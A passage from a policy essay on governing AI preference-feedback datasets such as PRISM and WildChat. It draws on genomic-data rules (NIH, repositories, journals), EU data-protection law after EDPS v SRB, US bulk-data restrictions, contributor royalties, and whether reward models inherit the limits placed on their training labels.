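An annotator who was paid well and knowingly agreed to commercial use has only a weak claim to royalties, much as someone who paints a shop for a fair wage has no claim on the shop's profits. HUGO's proposal does not address paid contributors, because its committee had in mind participants who gained nothing financially from taking part. But the painter knows what she is selling and to whom, while PRISM's participants could not know which companies would later use their words, so the comparison is weaker for them. The argument from wages is weaker still for someone who earned $2 an hour, and it does not apply to WildChat's users, who earned nothing. A fair wage is also not a good reason to withhold the results from the people who made them possible.

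Nobody can say what one label is worth. A developer could retrain the model without one person's labels and see whether it got worse, but doing this for everyone in Community Alignment would take 3,603 training runs, and the differences would usually be smaller than the random variation between two runs on the same data. Huang and Siddarth point out that much public web data is hard to trace to a particular person. Feedback is easier to trace, because whoever paid the contributors normally has a record of them and their work. A dataset's owner can use that record to divide a payment by hours worked, without estimating any label's effect on the model.

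That record creates a privacy risk, however, because to pay royalties for ten years, somebody has to keep names and bank details that long and be able to match them to contributions. A crowdwork platform or data trust could hold the list separately and tell the dataset's owner only the total to pay. If that still seems too risky, the owner could pay into a common fund for contributors instead.

Payment can also distort what people say. If a contributor's income rises with the chatbot's sales, she may pick the answers she thinks will sell instead of the ones she prefers. This temptation is tiny with an equal royalty, since each member of a group of 3,603 would receive less than 0.03% of any extra money her choices brought in. Bonuses for agreeing with the majority are much more dangerous because they penalize people for honestly reporting minority views, which value elicitation data is supposed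 to record. Paying a flat rate for time avoids this. If contributors also receive governance rights, a company or campaign group could sign up supporters who contribute a few labels just to get a vote. Requiring a minimum amount of work before voting would make this harder.

Open release makes it difficult to know whom to charge. Anyone can download PRISM without giving a name, and companies seldom disclose which datasets they trained on. The Cali Fund is meant to solve this problem. Large companies pay according to their size and industry, so the databases stay open and free and nobody has to track individual downloads. The design is sensible, but judging by the $7,085, it will probably raise very little unless governments make payment compulsory.

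The owner of a feedback dataset could also share benefits without a new law, for example by offering the data free for research and selling a separate licence for commercial training, with part of the fee going to contributors. Some companies would ignore the licence, but those with lawyers and a reputation to protect might prefer to pay. Huang and Siddarth warn that large rights-holders may respond to such schemes by rewriting their standard terms to claim all training rights. A crowdwork platform could do this to its workers, so the consent form should specify the contributors' share before they start work.

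For data already open, or that the owner wants to keep open, the surest approach is to deliver the benefits before release. The owner can pay contributors properly for their work and budget from the start for a summary of the results in each contributor's language. Contributors can also vote on the licence while the owner still controls the only copy.

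## Who would set and enforce the rules

A licence or a vote by contributors has little effect unless someone can penalise anyone who ignores it. Geneticists depend on a few organisations for money, publication and data, and any of these organisations can refuse to help a researcher who breaks the rules. AI companies can do without most of them.

### Where genomic rules get their force

Funders can act before anyone else. NIH expects researchers to deposit large-scale human genomic data produced with its money in an approved repository, and those who refuse put their grants at risk. The researchers' institution must certify that the data are suitable to share, according to a US Federal Register notice (2026).

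Many journals enforce data sharing by refusing to publish a paper on new DNA sequences until the researchers have deposited the sequences in a public database. But editors sometimes make exceptions. In 2001 *Science* published Celera's paper on the human genome while letting the company keep the data on its own website, under its own terms.

Institutions sign for their researchers and take on considerable responsibility. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), which covers people who build or maintain software for NIH's repositories, requires the institution to certify that the person in charge is in good standing and is not a student, trainee or postdoctoral researcher. If data is leaked, the team or its institution must tell NIH within 24 hours and send a detailed written report within three business days after that.

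The repository can then cut off access. Under the same terms, NIH can suspend a team's access to all of NIH's controlled data, not just the files involved, and can ask a court to stop a breach. Suspension is a serious threat to geneticists, who may need hundreds of studies from the same source over a career.

All these powers depend on someone noticing a breach. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has told NIH to monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively. This suggests that NIH had relied heavily on researchers to report themselves.

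### Five functions of good governance

*Toward better governance of human genomic data* (O'Doherty, Shabani and colleagues, 2021) sets out five things that the governance of a genomic database should achieve. The 24 specialists who wrote it drew the list from their experience of designing and assessing such systems. They did not test which rules work best, so the list is more useful for finding gaps than for scoring datasets. The table applies the list to PRISM, which is better documented than most feedback datasets.

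| Function | What it requires | How PRISM does |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling access | Clear procedures, few barriers, reasons for researchers to share | Well: anyone can download it for free, though upkeep depends on the original team |
| Complying with the law | A statement of which laws apply, and a system that follows them | Partly: the team had ethics approval, but users abroad must work out their own duties |
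| Supporting appropriate use and limiting harm | Limits on use, with oversight | Poorly: the terms forbid re-identification, but nobody reviews projects |
| Promoting equity | Help for people with less money, equipment or training | Partly: the data are free, but the computing needed to train models is not |
| Serving the public | A clear public purpose, with the public involved in defining it | Partly: the purpose is clear, but contributors have no say in later uses |

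A company's unpublished preference data would do worse on access, equity and public involvement, but might be better protected against misuse by outsiders.

PRISM does best on access and, as a result, worst on oversight, because nobody can review the uses of a file that anyone may download. O'Doherty and colleagues discuss this conflict but do not say which should take priority. They also point out that some uses offend people on moral or religious grounds without identifying anyone, so privacy law cannot prevent those uses. The Personal Genome Project, which publishes volunteers' genomes openly, deals with this by warning volunteers that some uses may upset them and that they will be unable to stop them.

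Removing identities involves a similar conflict. An owner who destroys the list linking codes to names makes contributors harder to re-identify, but can no longer contact them about new uses or find their records if they withdraw. As with royalty payments, a separate organisation could hold the list.

Equity also requires more than open access. About 88% of the genomes in genome-wide association studies came from people of European descent, according to O'Doherty and colleagues, and making the data free to download does not change who was sampled. HH has the same limitation because all its comparisons are in English.

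### What is missing when a company collects the data

Suppose an AI company hires annotators through an outsourcing firm and publishes their labels on Hugging Face. The company has no grant to lose, and it does not need a journal because it can announce the dataset in a blog post. AI conferences could require authors to deposit their data, but a company could stop submitting papers about its most valuable labels.

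When someone downloads a dataset from Hugging Face, nobody else signs to take responsibility for them. Hugging Face can close their account, but this is a weak penalty if they can open another, and the company has little reason to check what users do after a download. Its automatic approval would not count as controlled access under the draft policy that NIH (2025) published for comment, because the draft excludes repositories that only require users to register. To qualify, a repository would at least have to review requests in advance, verify identities, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. The comment period closed in March 2026, and NIH appears not to have issued a final version.

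A few other organisations could still put pressure on companies. Governments that buy chatbots could ask how the supplier collected and shared its feedback. Crowdwork platforms could refuse to advertise tasks that lack a proper consent form, a power that has no close equivalent in genomics. But platforms compete for customers, so one that acted alone might lose business.

A shared repository for many feedback datasets would restore one of the missing powers, the ability to deter misuse by revoking access. Losing access to 50 datasets could end a research project, which is a much stronger deterrent than the minor inconvenience of losing one small dataset.

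### Who could look after the data

A steward is the organisation that holds a dataset and decides who may use it. Five kinds are plausible.

| Steward | Who would pay | Whom it would answer to |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that collected the data | The laboratory | Its managers, and its owners or university |
| A hosting platform | Investors and paying customers | Its owners and customers |
| A university repository | Member universities, grants and deposit fees | The university and its funders |
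| A public body | Taxpayers | Ministers, the legislature and the courts |
| A commons run by contributors | Licence fees and donations | The contributors |

The laboratory knows its data best and can correct errors quickly, but it has a conflict of interest when its critics apply for access. A hosting platform is cheap and convenient for open data, but it would have to hire reviewers to handle sensitive data.

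University repositories already do similar work. ICPSR, an archive at the University of Michigan, has held social surveys for decades, including some that researchers can use only under a contract. Fees from member universities cover part of the cost. PRISM's profiles are more like those surveys than like genomes. The main danger is that a repository starts on a grant and runs out of money when the grant ends.

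A public body could last longer and could hold material too dangerous for a university, such as transcripts with accurate information about weapons, but a new government can change its priorities or close it. A commons gives contributors the most control, including over any royalties, but it needs money and elected representatives before it can review its first application.

Sharing one steward among many datasets would cost less than giving each dataset its own. A steward with five employees, including a lawyer and a security engineer, would cost $600,000 a year, assuming $120,000 per employee. By comparison, Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 in total for its red-team transcripts. If 20 datasets shared the steward, the cost would be $30,000 a year for each.

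The best arrangement is probably a hosting platform for open labels and a university repository for restricted ones, with contributors and independent researchers on the access committee. Companies could pay the repository a fee that rises with their revenue. They should commit to paying for several years, so that none can threaten to withdraw funding when the committee approves a critic's request for data.

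### When EU law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It gives extra protection to details of health, religion, political opinions and sex life, all of which appear in conversations with chatbots. Many feedback datasets are pseudonymised, which means that a code replaces each name and a separate record links the codes to people. Whether such data still count as personal was disputed until recently.

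The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, settled part of the dispute. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, labelled with codes instead of names, to the consultancy Deloitte. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, and the SRB went to court.

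The Court of Justice decided three points:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not examine its content, purpose or effects to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone. They may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and not for one that cannot.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the collector could identify them when it collected the data. It does not matter whether the recipient can.

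The case concerned the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way. A contributor's written reasons therefore clearly relate to her. A bare preference label probably does too, although the judges did not consider one. Kaushik and colleagues could argue in the US that most labels are information about the task, not the worker, but that argument would be difficult to make about preferences in the EU.

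Contributor 0412, for example, wrote that her boss had cut her shifts. Her labels are personal data for a collector that knows her name from its payment records. The same labels may not be personal data for a university that receives nothing else and cannot trace her. If the collector also publishes her remark and profile, a former colleague or an AI agent might identify her. In all of these cases, the collector must tell her about the planned release.

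The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has proposed a method for deciding when data are anonymous. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October and are still a draft. *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington on Inside Privacy, describes three tests. No combination of details should single out one person, nobody should be able to link a record to the same person's record elsewhere, and the data should not support specific conclusions about an individual. The record of the invented widow from Malawi who lives in Estonia would fail the first test. A dataset that fails needs further analysis of who could realistically identify people in it.

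Under the draft, a contractual promise counts for less than a legal ban, so an owner of feedback data could not rely on PRISM-style terms to call it anonymous. Re-identification may also count as reasonably likely if specialist services are readily available, and AI agents that attempt it for less than a dollar seem to fit that description. The blog post *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the draft's attention to context but considers the procedure too burdensome to seriously simplify the law.

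The definition could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position that would keep the existing definition but allow some use of sensitive data for AI training, with new safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing law still applied.

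### The right to erasure

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, for example after withdrawing the consent the organisation relied on. If the organisation has published the data, it must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. That might mean emailing registered users, or just posting a notice if downloads were anonymous.

Researchers can refuse a request for erasure if it would make their work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's data from a dataset of 3,603 people would seldom do that. The EDPB's guidelines on scientific research explain when researchers may limit the right to erasure, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

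A dataset owner who plans to destroy the list of contributors' names could first give each contributor a private receipt with their annotator ID. The contributor could then use the ID to have their records erased, but anyone else who saw the receipt could look up that contributor's answers.

Erasure is much harder once a model has been trained on the data. Since 2024, European regulators have held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so an owner cannot assume that an erasure request applies only to the dataset. Retraining a large chatbot to remove one person's data would usually be out of proportion to the benefit, but leaving that data out of the next version would take very little effort.

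### American limits on who may receive data

The US restricts some transfers of personal data for national security reasons. The Justice Department's Bulk Data Rule, issued in 2025, is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Even with names removed, a dataset is covered if it contains genomes from more than 100 people, health records from more than 10,000, or identifiers such as internet addresses, linked to other personal details, from more than 100,000.

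PRISM and Community Alignment have too few contributors to reach the last two thresholds. WildChat might reach the highest one, because its larger release contains more than 1.8 million scrambled addresses from around the world. But the rule mainly covers commercial deals, such as sales, licences and supplier contracts, and it excludes data that anyone can already get from an open repository. A free download would therefore probably fall outside the rule, but a company that sold private chat logs to a Chinese laboratory might break it.

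NIH's own ban is simpler. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in the same six countries, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, have been barred from NIH's controlled-access repositories since 4 April 2025. Researchers elsewhere can still apply through a qualified institution. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that NIH also ended existing projects in the barred countries. The ban covers data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental health, and applies to an institution based on its location, whether or not it has misused data.

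Under standards from NIH (2025), the repositories it supports have also had to use common access procedures since November 2025 and meet new security requirements since February 2026. Universities do part of the enforcement. In October 2026, UCLA announced a review process for sharing data with the six countries, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026). More than a dozen other universities had also complied with the federal restrictions. UCLA's announcement came months after the restrictions took effect, so even strict federal rules can be slow to reach individual researchers.

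### Whether a reward model inherits the restrictions on its labels

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes generative models trained on controlled-access genomes, including the models' parameters, as "data derivatives". Approved researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with approved collaborators. They must delete it when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

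NIH adopted these limits because a model may memorise and leak its training data. It called the limits a temporary pause and promised further guidance, which it appears not to have issued yet. The drawback is that a model may no longer exist when someone wants to check a published result. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments.

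A reward model is somewhat safer than a generative one because it returns a score and cannot reproduce Dana's message. Someone might still be able to tell from its scores whether a conversation was in the training data. Feng and colleagues tested this risk only on finished chatbots.

Restrictions that exist to protect privacy should therefore apply until the model passes a leakage test. Suppose the owner withholds 10,000 random comparisons and trains a reward model on the rest. The owner then runs the best known attack for identifying training data on the withheld comparisons and on 10,000 training comparisons, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags only 10 of the withheld ones. If it also flags about 10 of the training comparisons, the attacker has learned almost nothing. If it flags 1,000, a tenth of the training comparisons are exposed, and about 99% of the flags are correct when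 the attacker tests equal numbers of each. The owner should repeat the test with every comparison from some contributors withheld, to see whether the model reveals who took part.

If a model passes testing, that shows only that known attacks fail against it, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Models trained on raw interviews should therefore stay on the secure platform even if they pass.

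Restrictions on how the data may be used need different treatment. If contributors refused commercial use, a company should not be able to avoid that restriction by training a reward model on their data and selling the chatbot it produces. The condition should cover the reward model and any chatbot trained with it, however little of the data either one reveals. Enforcing this would be difficult because outsiders can rarely tell which labels influenced a chatbot, so the data use agreement would need to allow an audit. The condition should probably not cover text that the chatbot writes, because such text spreads across the web and a developer could break the condition without knowing it.

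A filter trained on red-team transcripts might contain no readable attacks, but someone with a copy could privately try thousands of new attacks against it until one got through. If the owner offered the filter as an online service instead, they could notice and block these attempts.

### Whether central rules would favour large laboratories and national blocs

Large AI companies can collect their own feedback, so restrictions on shared data burden everyone else more. The cost of complying is also largely fixed, since a lawyer and a secure server cost about the same for a team of five as for a company of 5,000. AMIA raised a similar concern about NIH's draft policy, asking the agency to avoid prescriptive security standards that burden institutions with fewer resources. If large companies also fund the steward, they may press for standards that they already meet and smaller rivals do not.

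A steward could also restrict researchers' access by country. If an American repository held feedback from people in Hong Kong under rules like NIH's, universities in California could study that feedback but universities in Hong Kong could not.

The usual reply is that large laboratories already have most of the control. They hold the biggest collections and choose what to publish, and Anthropic's researchers complained that they had to make their 2022 decision without a neutral forum. A steward would give outsiders access to more data than they have now if it could require companies to deposit it, but to less if it only restricted data that is already public. A steward should therefore leave labels without annotator IDs open, and publish its approval rates and waiting times for companies, universities and independent applicants, so that anyone could see whether it favoured the largest applicants.

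Several stewards could apply common rules without a central office by using the same codes for permitted uses and accepting one another's checks. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health has developed a system called Passports that lets researchers take digital proof of their identity and approvals from one repository to another. A similar system for feedback data would let a small team go through vetting once instead of 20 times.

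This reply is weaker on national blocs, because a shared credential cannot override a government's ban. Stewards in several countries could each hold a copy so that no single government controlled all access, but each extra copy could be leaked. That risk is worth taking for coarse profiles and labels with annotator IDs, but not for raw interviews. For interviews, a steward could run an approved foreign researcher's code itself and send back only checked results, if the law in its country allowed even that.
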